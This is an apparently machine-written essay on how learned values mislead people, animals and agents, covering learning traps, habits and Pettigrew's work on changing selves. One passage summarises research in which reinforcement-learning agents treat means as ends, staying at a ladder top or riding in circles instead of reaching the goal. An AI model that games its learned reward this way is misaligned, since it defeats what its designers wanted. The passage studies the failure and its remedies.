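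Sims and colleagues built an idealised Bayesian learner that started without information about how many past choices affected rewards, or how, and gave it each student's choices and rewards. Halfway through the task, the data from about half of the students led it to rate the tempting option as the best in the long run. If it chose at random, it would need more than 20,000 choices to identify the better long-run option, which would take a person about 24 hours in the laboratory. Choosing the same option many times in a row would teach it much faster, because this shows how rewards change when one option dominates, but the task gave students no hint to do so.

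The analysis explains why practice helped so little, but it explains less well why people given an explicit hint still went wrong, since the hint told them what the ideal learner had to find out. The ideal learner also started with no preference for simple rules, so a person who expected pay to depend on a simple count of past choices might have learned sooner. Choosing A in the example is a mistake for someone who knows how the options work, unless she discounts the future heavily. It may be reasonable for someone who has to learn from the payments alone, because they are misleading evidence.

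The best remedies therefore show people the effect of their past choices. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, found that cues showing the current state of the task helped people resist the short-term reward. But information about the other option can make matters worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) found that people made much worse long-term choices when told what they would have earned by choosing differently. In the example, someone who chose B would learn each time that A would have paid 2 more, but not how choosing A would have affected the rewards from the next ten choices.

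Herrnstein and colleagues compare the problem to overwork. One evening at the office does little harm to family life, but many evenings make time at home less enjoyable, which makes work look better by comparison. Other researchers have applied the same idea to addiction.

### Options a learner stops trying

A learning trap can form even when choices don't affect the rewards the options give. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. B is better, with an average reward of 0.6. A learner tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing B if they tie.

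If B's first result is 0, the learner switches to A and never returns. If it is 1, the learner stays with B until its zeros outnumber its ones. Let x be the probability that this ever happens, starting from equal numbers. Either the next result is a 0, or it is a 1 and the zeros must then catch up by two steps instead of one. Each step has the same probability x, so

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The correct one is 2/3, because B gives a reward more than half the time, so its ones tend to outnumber its zeros. Two-thirds of learners end up choosing A forever, 60% of them after a single bad result from B. The average learner eventually earns about 0.53 per choice instead of 0.6.

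Only estimates that are too low persist in this way, because a learner that rated B too highly would keep choosing it and discover the error. Jerker Denrell and James March described this bias in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. In their models, learners who repeat what has worked come to avoid risky and new options, including some that would have earned more reward. Such a learner can seem to dislike risk when it has only had bad luck.

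Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook tested a similar situation in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). People played a game in which they decided whether to eat nourishing and harmful kinds of bean, and found out what a bean did only if they ate it. They learned to recognise the harmful beans better than the good ones, because they avoided good beans that they wrongly thought were harmful and so didn't discover the mistake. When the game showed the effect of every bean, eaten or not, the difference disappeared.

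Exploration lets the learner escape the trap. If it picks an option at random on one choice in ten, it tries B at least once in every 20 choices on average. After one bad result from B, it needs five more tries of B on average to have seen as many ones as zeros, which takes about 100 choices. In the long run the learner favours B and earns about 0.595 per choice, 0.005 less than if it always chose B, because it still sometimes tries A.

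That loss is small because neither option is dangerous. If each choice of B lost 10, the same amount of exploration would lose slightly more than the learner earned from A. So it makes sense to try unfamiliar restaurants more freely than unfamiliar mushrooms. A learner can also explore less as it gains experience, as long as it never stops completely.

An optimistic starting estimate is another remedy. If the learner starts as though B had already given a reward of 1 five times, the chance that it ever abandons B falls from two in three to about 9%. However, it also takes longer to give up on an option that really is worse. If B gave a reward with probability 0.4, the learner would try it 30 times on average before leaving, instead of 5, and lose 3 units of reward in total instead of 0.5.

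People don't always explore enough to escape a learning trap. In *The Limits of Learning* (2018), Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis describe one that arises from attention. Someone who decides that one feature predicts bad results may stop attending to other features, and so avoid many harmless things that share the first. People in their experiments reliably fell into this trap, even when the researchers tried to help them out of it. In *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More Than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task* (2022), Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik found that young children explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its true structure better. Like the adults, the children expected to lose out by exploring, but they explored anyway. Adults who saw the kind of evidence the children had gathered learned as well as the children, which suggests that the adults had mainly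 lacked evidence.

### Values learned by comparison

Some learned values reflect how an option compared with the alternatives available at the time, so they can guide choices well in that situation but poorly in others. In *State-Dependent Learning and Suboptimal Choice* (2005), Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings on one food source when they were hungry and another when they had recently eaten. The birds later tended to prefer the source they had used while hungry, even when it involved a longer wait. Food had made more difference to them when they were hungry, and they seem to have continued to value that source more highly as a result.

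Pompilio and Kacelnik got a similar result in *Context-Dependent Utility Overrides Absolute Memory as a Determinant of Choice* (2010) by varying each option's alternative instead of the birds' hunger. They trained starlings on pairs of options with different delays to food, then offered new pairings. The birds' pecking as they waited indicated that they remembered the delays, which was the information they needed to choose well. But they chose according to whether an option had been the better or the worse one in its original pair.

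Stefano Palminteri's research group has studied the same effect in people. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2021), Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri had people learn about pairs of symbols. In one pair, the symbols paid either 10 points or nothing, and in another they paid either 1 point or nothing. The better symbol in each pair paid 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The researchers explain the results with a learner that rescales each reward to the range it has met in that pair:

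rescaled reward = (reward − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A win then counts as 1 in both pairs, although it is worth ten times as much in the first.

| Symbol | Average points | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Better symbol in the 10-point pair | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse symbol in the 10-point pair | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Better symbol in the 1-point pair | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse symbol in the 1-point pair | 0.25 | 0.25 |

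Within each original pair, the rescaled values lead to the right choice. But if the learner must choose between the worse symbol from the 10-point pair and the better one from the 1-point pair, it picks the second and gives up 1.75 points on average. People tended to make the same mistake. When the researchers made the original pairs easier to learn, for example by also showing the result of the unchosen symbol, people learned them better but made the mistake more often.

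The effect extends beyond the groups that psychologists usually study. In *Comparing Experience- and Description-Based Economic Preferences Across 11 Countries* (2024), Hernán Anllo and colleagues tested 561 people in countries with very different cultures and incomes, and found that context affected learned values in every country. Participants also chose between lotteries with stated odds and prizes. Their attitudes to risk in those choices differed between countries and did not explain the mistakes they made when choosing by learned values.

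Rescaling helps a learner notice small differences. A half-point gap is easy to miss on a scale that runs up to 10 but stands out on one that runs only to 1. A learner that will always face the same pairs loses nothing by rescaling and may learn faster. But rescaling can mislead a learner that has to compare options from different pairs, much as someone might take the best job in a poor town without considering an ordinary job in a rich one.

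People can adjust for this context effect if they know what kinds of choices they will face later. In *Human Value Learning and Representation Reflect Rational Adaptation to Task Demands* (2022), Keno Juechems and colleagues gave two groups identical learning experiences but led only one to expect choices across contexts. That group learned values closer to the real amounts. The context effect therefore arises partly because people scale values to suit the choices they expect, and it does the most harm when those expectations are wrong.

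### Values that outlast their cause

An accurate value can also become wrong later if the outcome stops being worth having. The full rats in Balleine's experiment kept pressing a lever for food they did not want until they tasted it again. After long training, rats can fail to adjust even when they have already learned that the food is bad. In a 1982 study, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with sickness. When he returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets he had never paired with sickness.

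Psychologists call the second kind of behaviour a *habit*, an action that depends on the situation and no longer on what the outcome is worth. The usual explanation is that a learner can value an action in two ways. It can work out what the action leads to and how much it wants that outcome now, or it can store one number for the action and look it up.

Suppose pressing the lever has a stored value of 8 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the food becomes worthless, a learner that works out the consequences stops at once, but one that relies on the stored value lowers it by a tenth with each press and needs 20 presses to bring it below 1. Looking up a stored value is quicker and takes less effort, so it is sensible when outcomes rarely change in value, which a learner has good reason to expect after long training in a stable situation.

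Such habits are hard to produce in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that people who practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who practised for one day cut back. Sanne de Wit and colleagues then tried to produce habits through extra training in five experiments, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). All five failed, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 result, and people who trained longer were no less flexible than the others.

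People may still have habits despite this result. Days of practice in a laboratory are short compared with years of driving the same route. People in experiments also tend to pay attention, which may be enough to keep a habit from controlling what they do. *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019), by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, supports this second explanation. After people had practised a set of responses for several days, the researchers changed which responses were correct. People could avoid the old responses when they had longer to react, but made them when they had very little time, which showed that the old value was still there.

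Animals can sometimes revise a learned value without experiencing the reward again. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, describes rats that learned to avoid a lever because its appearance meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state and had only learned to associate the lever with something unpleasant.

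A learner that stored only the average of past rewards could not have done this, because its value for the lever would still have been negative. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt and valued the salt according to their current need. Balleine's rats, however, had to taste the food before their behaviour changed, perhaps because approaching a cue depends on a different kind of learning from pressing a lever to get something. Salt may also be a special case, since a rat that lacks it seeks it without having to learn that it helps.

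The remedy depends on why the learned value is out of date. If the learner hasn't noticed that the outcome is now worth less, experiencing it again is enough. If the learner knows this but acts out of habit, pausing before acting may help more. For example, someone who drives towards her old office on a Saturday out of habit knows where she wants to go, and only needs to think about it before she reaches the turn.

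### Means valued as ends

A learner that comes to value the steps leading to a reward, as the rats in Parkinson's experiment valued the cue, can mistake a step for a reward that it can collect repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how serious this mistake can be for an artificial agent that learns its goals from people.

The example has three states. In the starting state, the agent earns nothing and has a small chance of leaving at each step. It then reaches a middle state, where each step earns −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to a goal that gives a large reward, and from there it returns to the start. Suppose the chance of leaving the start is 1 in 100 and the goal's reward is 100. If the agent always moves on from the middle state, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per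 step. Staying in the middle state earns −1 per step, the worst the agent can do.

The middle state nevertheless has a high value, because an agent that has reached it has got past the long wait. Measured from the starting state, it is worth about 97 and the goal about 99. Now suppose that the agent's reward function is a mixture,

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value of each state and β is the degree of confusion between them. If β is 0.03, the agent receives about 1.9 per step for staying in the middle state and 1.0 for going round the circuit, so it stays. A mixture of just over 2% is enough to change its behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens at any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, if the goal pays enough and is hard enough to reach again.

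The confusion can arise from a standard way of learning what people want. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the method assumes that she prefers the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip is heading. Someone may prefer a clip in which the agent reaches the foot of a ladder because she can see that the ladder leads to a key. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by both their reward and what they lead to, then with enough comparisons the method learns the value of each state and wrongly treats it as the reward, so β in the formula is 1.

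The proofs of severe failure apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues accept that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind. Their best practical example is an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent with a reward function learned from human judgments climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Designers have made the same mistake when writing reward functions by hand. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles near the goal without reaching it.

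There is a well-known remedy for designers who want to reward progress. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a bonus for progress leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

g·Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where g is the discount factor and Φ is any score for how promising a state is. With g close to 1, the agent gains by reaching the middle state, gets almost nothing for staying there, and gives the bonus back when it returns to the start. Riding in circles no longer pays. But the designer has to know which rewards are bonuses for progress, and someone who learns a reward function from human choices doesn't. Marklund and colleagues suggest that future methods might separate ends from means in what people choose, but they doubt that the separation could be perfect.

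Like the agent, people come to value the means to an end. Someone who has saved all her life may find it hard to spend the money when she retires. If she wanted the money only for what it would buy, she is making the agent's mistake, but if she has come to enjoy being rich, keeping it may give her what she now wants.

### When present values are a good guide

Even a correct value can mislead a learner that cannot recover from a loss, because the value is an average over everything that might happen, while each learner lives through only one series of events. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that delivers parcels by either a direct route or a safe one. The direct route earns 90 points per delivery, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route always earns 80. The direct route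 has the higher average, about 89 points per trip, but a robot that always takes it completes only 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points after that.

Losses can cause this problem even when they aren't final. In another of their examples, a gambler bets on a fair coin, gaining 50% of her stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. If she bets everything each time, her expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But a win and a loss together leave her with 90% of what she had (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), so in the long run she is almost certain to lose nearly everything. If she bets a quarter of her wealth each time, a win and a loss leave her with slightly more than she started with.

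Present values are therefore most reliable when a learner can recover from a bad result, its choices have little effect on the rewards its options will give later, it keeps learning about the options it is not choosing, and it learned its values in conditions like the ones it now faces. Choosing where to have lunch comes close to meeting these conditions. A bad meal does no lasting harm, today's choice hardly changes tomorrow's menu, and colleagues report on the places one has stopped going to. Choosing how many evenings to spend at work is much further from meeting them, because the effects build up slowly and one has little chance to see how a different pattern would have turned out.

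More feedback does not always improve choices. Showing people the results of options they did not choose freed them from the trap in the bean game. The same kind of information led to worse choices when the tempting option reduced later pay, and it strengthened the context effect in the experiments with symbols. Before relying on such information, a learner needs to know whether it lacks evidence about an option or fails to see what choosing that option leads to.

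## Which values should a person choose by when values change?

A man who overworks for years may regret it because he still wants the family life he has damaged. But if the long hours have left him caring little for evenings at home, he may judge that things turned out well. Decision theory usually evaluates choices by a fixed set of values, so it doesn't readily show which values to use when a person's values before a choice differ from those after it.

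### The potential addict

The standard example of this problem comes from the economist Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). A woman is thinking of trying an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and then stop. Her second choice is never to take it, and she ranks addiction last. If she starts, however, she will come to prefer continuing to stopping.

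Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares three ways a person whose tastes will change might choose. A *naive* person chooses whatever looks best at each point and ignores the coming change. For example, she starts taking a drug intending to stop, but carries on and ends up with the outcome she first ranked last.

If she is *sophisticated*, she works backwards from what she would do later. She sees that she would not stop once she had started, so her choice is between addiction and abstaining, and she abstains. Robert Strotz described this method in 1955 and called it consistent planning. A person rejects every plan that she expects to abandon and picks the best of the rest.

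If she is *resolute*, she foresees the same change but decides to follow her first judgment anyway. She tries the drug and then stops because she planned to, although by then she would rather go on. Edward McClennen, who developed this idea in 1990, argued that people who can keep to their plans do better by their own standards than people who cannot. That is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is less clearly a reason to stop when she now prefers to continue and has learned nothing new. A sophisticated chooser might also doubt that she could keep to her plan once addicted.

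As Hammond points out in *Rationality in Economics*, Odysseus added the option of hearing the Sirens safely by arranging beforehand that he could not steer towards the rocks, however much he later wanted to. His crew's situation was closer to abstaining, because they were not allowed to listen.

If the woman could settle everything in a single decision, she would choose to try the drug and stop. She loses that outcome only because she has to choose in two stages. Most theories of rational choice assume that dividing a decision into stages should not affect the result. Hammond therefore suggests treating the potential addict as two people with different tastes who are playing a game. The naive chooser mistakenly plans as if the second player shared her aims.

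Preferences can also reverse without a drug. People and other animals value a reward more as it gets closer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that they can come to prefer a small early reward to a larger later one. Suppose a woman can have £10 in ten days or £15 in twelve, and she divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait. Today the £10 is worth £0.91 to her and the £15 is worth £1.15, so she plans to wait for the £15. Ten days later, the £10 is worth £10 and the £15 only £5, so she takes the £10.

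Foreseeing a reversal does not always help. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* compares how naive people, who don't foresee the reversal, and sophisticated people, who do, divide money over three periods. The two usually spend differently, but in 1968 Robert Pollak found a special case in which they spend the same amounts. Suppose a woman has £120, her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what she spends, and she always counts later periods half as much as the present one. She plans to spend £60, £30 and £30, but in the second period she divides the remaining £60 into £40 and £20. If she had foreseen this, she would still have spent £60 at the start. With logarithmic satisfaction, saving 10% more is worth the same to her however she later divides her savings, so knowing that she will depart from her plan gives her no reason to save more or less.

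A woman who always means to save for retirement and never does is failing by a standard she still holds, whereas an addict may no longer hold any such standard. The earlier preference does not always deserve protection, however. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He favours this now, but he knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. If he signs, he binds himself against a later preference, as Odysseus did, but few people would compare his later concern for his children to an addiction. Commitment can help a person get what he wants at one time by preventing him from getting what he wants at another, so whether he should use it depends on which of his values ought to decide.

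### Deciding by present values

One answer is that a person should choose by her present values, because she has no other standpoint from which to choose. Values she no longer holds, or does not yet hold, can motivate her only if she now cares about them. Derek Parfit discussed a theory of this kind, which he called the present-aim theory, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Choosing by present values need not be short-sighted. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme offers Erik a trip to a theme park when he is 90, in return for £50 now. He loves roller coasters today but probably won't at 90. Judged by his present love of roller coasters alone, he should pay. But he presumably also cares now about whether he will enjoy his old age, which is a reason to keep the £50. The theory gives the sensible answer if Erik has this concern, but it provides no grounds for telling him to have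 it if he doesn't.

Some people also have preferences about their own preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He could decide by that wish and spend more time with a friend who jokes a lot. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to this as a general solution. However, the two levels of preference often change together. A woman may prefer to remain childless and be glad she has that preference, then have a child, prefer being a parent, and be glad of that preference instead. Her preferences about her preferences would then not settle which values she should choose by.

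The philosopher Sarah Moss raised the case for present values as an objection to Pettigrew. She argued that his present values already include however much he cares about his values at other times, so he has nothing left to work out. Pettigrew replies that this would be right if values only summarized a person's choices, but he thinks desires are real mental states with real strengths, and that how much weight a person should give her past and future desires is a separate question. The two views differ on whether a person can get that weight wrong. If Erik gives no thought to his old age, Pettigrew can say that Erik has weighed his own interests badly, while a defender of present values can say only that he is unusual.

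### Tastes that never change

George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that the problem arises. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they argued that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On their account, people want a few basic things, such as the enjoyment of music, and produce them from goods, time and skill. A man who listens to more music at 40 than at 20 has the same taste for it, but he gets more enjoyment from each hour because he has had more practice.

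In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Kevin Murphy applied this approach to drugs, where past use builds a habit instead of a skill. Suppose, for example, that drinking this month gives a person a habit next month, and a month without drinking ends it. Her satisfaction in any month is as follows.

| | Abstains this month | Drinks this month |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 0 | 1 |
| Habit | −3 | −1 |

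These numbers never change. Suppose two women both count each month 60% as much as the one before. The first has no drinking habit. If she started, she would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later month, for a discounted total of −0.5, so she never starts. The second already has the habit and never quits, because carrying on gives her a total of −2.5 and quitting gives −3. The two women have the same tastes, patience and foresight, so past consumption can have a lasting effect on choices without changing what a person fundamentally values.

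The theory predicts that people will respond to expected future prices. A less patient woman, who gives each month only 45% as much weight as the one before, would start drinking because her total is about 0.18. If she learned that, from next month, a higher price would reduce her satisfaction from each drink by 0.5, the total would fall to about −0.23 and she would not start, even though today's price had not changed. In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that smokers cut back after American states passed a cigarette tax but before it took effect. They also showed that smokers who look ahead but struggle with self-control would do the same, so the finding does not establish that tastes are stable.

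Critics say that the general theory cannot be tested, because an economist can explain any change in behaviour by a change in an unobservable stock of skill or habit. Its predictions about prices can be tested, but the tests can mislead. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied a standard test to national sales figures, and their results suggested that people were rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges. If a prediction failed, an economist could also revise the assumed habit and keep the claim about tastes. Stigler and Becker might accept this, since they were recommending a way of doing research. Economists who explain behaviour by a change in tastes tend to stop looking for other causes, which they may find if they look for changes in prices and skills.

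The economist Yuengert objects more specifically that the theory does not explain why addicts restrict their own options. Some alcoholics take a drug that makes them sick if they drink, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. If people had unchanging tastes and accurate foresight, those who didn't want to drink would not drink, and they would have no use for the drug.

Philosophers have asked whether some deeper value stays fixed when tastes seem to change. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, argue that new information cannot explain every change in what people want, and that even basic preferences sometimes change. Pettigrew accepts a fixed value in simple cases. For example, a man who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays should choose chocolate when he orders on Monday for delivery on Friday. He values the pleasure of eating on both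 days, and only its source changes.

A career is harder to treat this way. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions, so the conservation job would suit her fairly well and police work would frustrate her. But police work would probably teach her to value conformity much more, and she would then like the job. Her only constant value seems to be getting what she approves of at the time.

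If that were her fixed value, she should accept any change in herself, however drastic, that brought her life and her values into closer agreement. Pettigrew objects that this gives her current values too little weight. This view also undervalues long projects. He imagines a novelist who cares only about having finished a book, and who will stop caring once she has. She never has what she wants while she wants it, but it would be odd to call her irrational for writing.

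### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome s is then a weighted average,

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

where U₁(s) is how much the first self values the outcome and α₁ is the weight that self receives. The weights add up to 1. If a person isn't sure what will happen, she multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that she now gives it. Her other selves cannot object to her using her present beliefs, because they all want those beliefs to be true and she has done her best. They could object if she used only her present values.

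Pettigrew gives these figures for Aneri.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Becomes a conservation officer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, the police job scores 5.33 and the conservation job 5, so she should join the police. If her past self gets no weight, her present self gets a weight of α and her future self gets the rest, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α). This is less than 5 if α is above 5/7, or about 71%, in which case she should choose conservation.

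But the weights are hard to choose. The potential addict's problem can come back if selves who are close in time or who resemble the present one get more weight, though favouring them seems natural. Suppose before she starts, she values trying the drug and stopping at 10, abstaining at 5 and addiction at 0. Once she has started, she will value addiction at 10 and stopping at 4. If her present self always gets 70% of the weight, stopping scores 8.2 at first and addiction scores 3, so she starts, planning to stop. The addicted self is then the present one, so stopping scores 5.8 and addiction 7, and she carries on.

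With equal weights, stopping scores 7 and addiction 5 both before and after she starts, so she stops as planned. But if the addiction were strong enough that she would come to value it at 20, its score would rise to 10 and, on this view, she should become an addict. Pettigrew could reply that the strength of a craving is a poor measure of how much someone values a thing. That seems right, but then someone has to decide which desires count before working out the average.

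The figures also have to be on the same scale. A standard way to measure how much someone values an outcome is to ask what chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst she would accept in exchange for it. This fixes the outcome's place between her best and her worst, but the numbers at the two ends are arbitrary, like the numbers Celsius and Fahrenheit give to the freezing and boiling points of water. If Aneri joined the police, halving all of her future self's figures would describe that self equally well, and the 10 in the table would become 5. The figures for the conservation job would stay at 5, because her values would not change in that job. The police job would then score lower than the conservation job unless her future self got all the weight.

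John Harsanyi suggested that people can compare lives by imagining themselves in each. But someone who has never had a child may be unable to imagine a parent's point of view. Another method sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who imagined worse and worse tortures would then raise the value of everything else, including a lemon ice cream. He prefers to set the scales for two selves by matching gaps in value between outcomes that are the same size for both.

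The answer can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes, a difficulty that Matthias Hild first raised about groups. Suppose Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would value a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and is 75% sure that the film is a biography. Noni's values are reversed, and she is 75% sure that it is a drama. Each expects the film to be worth 1, so it seems that they should go. But the average of their values is −1 for either kind of film, so they should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen with one person's present and future selves. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about. People can rarely do this, particularly when they do not know what they will come to care about.

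### Changes that nobody can assess in advance

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of the most important choices are of this kind. One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful and you can't understand it until you try, but they now judge it by a vampire's values. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. The experience teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, and it may also change what she values. If so, she cannot say beforehand how much being a parent would be worth to her, and she has no figure to use in a calculation like Aneri's.

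Pettigrew replies that a person can treat her future values as one more thing she is unsure about. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she would come to value parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −4. Parenthood then has an expected value of 4.4, which she can compare with the value of remaining childless. She could base the probabilities on what has happened to people like her.

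Paul objects that someone who chose this way would be deciding the course of her life from statistics about strangers and not from her own point of view. Moss has suggested, more precisely, that decisions should rest on knowledge, and that statistics about other parents do not give a woman knowledge about herself. But people accept or refuse operations based on statistics about other patients, and it isn't obvious why choosing parenthood should be different. Paul suggests that people choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. They can then choose rationally without predicting whether they will like it.

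Another reply is that much of what matters about these choices doesn't depend on what they feel like. A woman may want to bring up a child because she thinks it worthwhile, or decide against it because she would have to give up caring for her father. She can assess reasons like these in advance.

Being glad of such a choice afterwards may not show that it was a good one, because the choice may have changed the values by which a person judges it. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem in 2019 for nudges, small changes to how options are presented that steer people towards one of them. On one test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. But as Pettigrew explains, a nudge may lead to an experience that changes someone's values, and she may then approve of the nudge only because of that change.

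A person can also expect to be glad of her own decision and still be wrong to make it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about the age of 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to prefer that child to any other she might have had, and will be glad she didn't wait. Almost everyone would still advise her to wait. Expected regret can be just as unhelpful. Another of Pettigrew's characters knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the book no longer met them. She will regret her choice whether or not she writes it.

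### If other rewards would have left other values

Even someone who decides entirely by her present values may wonder whether to trust them. Food tastes formed in childhood can last for decades, and she might now want different things if her early rewards had been different. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) notes that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy, or whether a person's choices are truly her own. Two older arguments bear on this question.

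Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the term *adaptive preference* for cases like this, in which a person stops wanting something because she can't have it, usually without noticing. This differs from learning and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised. Suppose a woman moves to a city and comes to prefer it to the country. If she would still prefer the city after moving back, she has probably learned something about the two places. If her preference switches every time she moves, it depends only on where she lives.

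Elster also proposed a condition for ruling out this kind of adaptation. If a person is free to do what she wants and equally free not to, necessity has not shaped what she wants. The fox fails the condition because he isn't free to eat the grapes. A woman who says she never wanted to go to university also fails it if her country bars women from universities. Her contentment is weak evidence that the ban does her no harm. But failing the condition does not prove that a preference is adaptive, since some people would not go to university even if they could.

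G. A. Cohen worried that people hold some convictions because of where they were raised or educated. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he recalls choosing to study philosophy at Oxford instead of Harvard. Most philosophers trained at Oxford in his day accepted a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen accepted it, but believed he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. He had the same worry about religious and political convictions, including the egalitarian ones he had learned in a communist family in Montreal.

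Cohen argues that it seems unreasonable to hold a conviction without some reason to think one's grounds are better than those of equally thoughtful people who grew up differently. Most people have no such reason for their deepest convictions. Yet it also seems wrong to call nearly everyone unreasonable, and Cohen did not claim to resolve this conflict.

One reply, which Roger White has defended, is that a person already knows that thoughtful people disagree, and learning where a conviction came from usually adds little to that. A more general reply is that every value has a history. Someone who gave up their values because other experiences would have produced different ones would have to give up all of them, including the value they place on being reasonable. Any values they adopted instead would also have histories.

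The challenge is also stronger for some values than for others. A man who prefers rice to wheat because he grew up eating rice isn't claiming that everyone should prefer it, so he has nothing to defend against people who grew up with wheat. Someone who believes that inequality is unjust thinks that people who disagree are mistaken, so she must ask why her upbringing led her to the truth and theirs didn't. On De Font-Reaulx's account, learned values are estimates of something real, which makes even tastes more like convictions. The man could then be wrong about whether rice suits him, and how he acquired the taste would be relevant evidence.

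People gain some control over their preferences by reflecting on how those preferences formed. John Christman has proposed that a preference is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she been paying attention to the process. A man who learns that he wants an expensive car only because of years of advertising may reject the desire, while one who traces his love of music to a patient teacher may be grateful. But people judge their preferences by standards that came from the same history, so someone whose preferences have adapted completely to their circumstances will approve of them.

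Reflection can also miss part of what a person values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. She rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans a meal she still begins by asking which of the two to have. If she began by asking whether she wanted something spicy, she might choose a different dinner. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options. Masha could examine and approve every reason she gives for her choices without noticing that she still divides her options along religious lines.

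It therefore helps to look at how a value formed as well as whether its holder endorses it. Suppose one woman loves the sea because she grew up beside it and enjoyed swimming, and another hates it because a wave knocked her over when she was four and she has never gone back. Both attitudes have a *contingent* origin, since other experiences would have led to other attitudes. But the first woman has swum hundreds of times and would probably have found out if the sea didn't suit her. The second woman's dislike also has a *distorting* origin, because it would have lasted whether or not the sea suited her. So does the fox's opinion of the grapes, which depends on whether he can reach them and not on how they taste. On this view, a contingent origin undermines a value only when later experience could not have corrected it.

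A distorting origin does not prove that a value is wrong either. The second woman might hate the sea even if she gave it a fair chance. She has reason to be less sure of her dislike and to try a swim, which is easy to do. A man who suspects that his upbringing put him off religious life or a career in the army has no such easy test. He would need years to give either a fair trial, and by then he might be judging it by values he had learned from it.

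## What should an agent do when it can influence its own later values?

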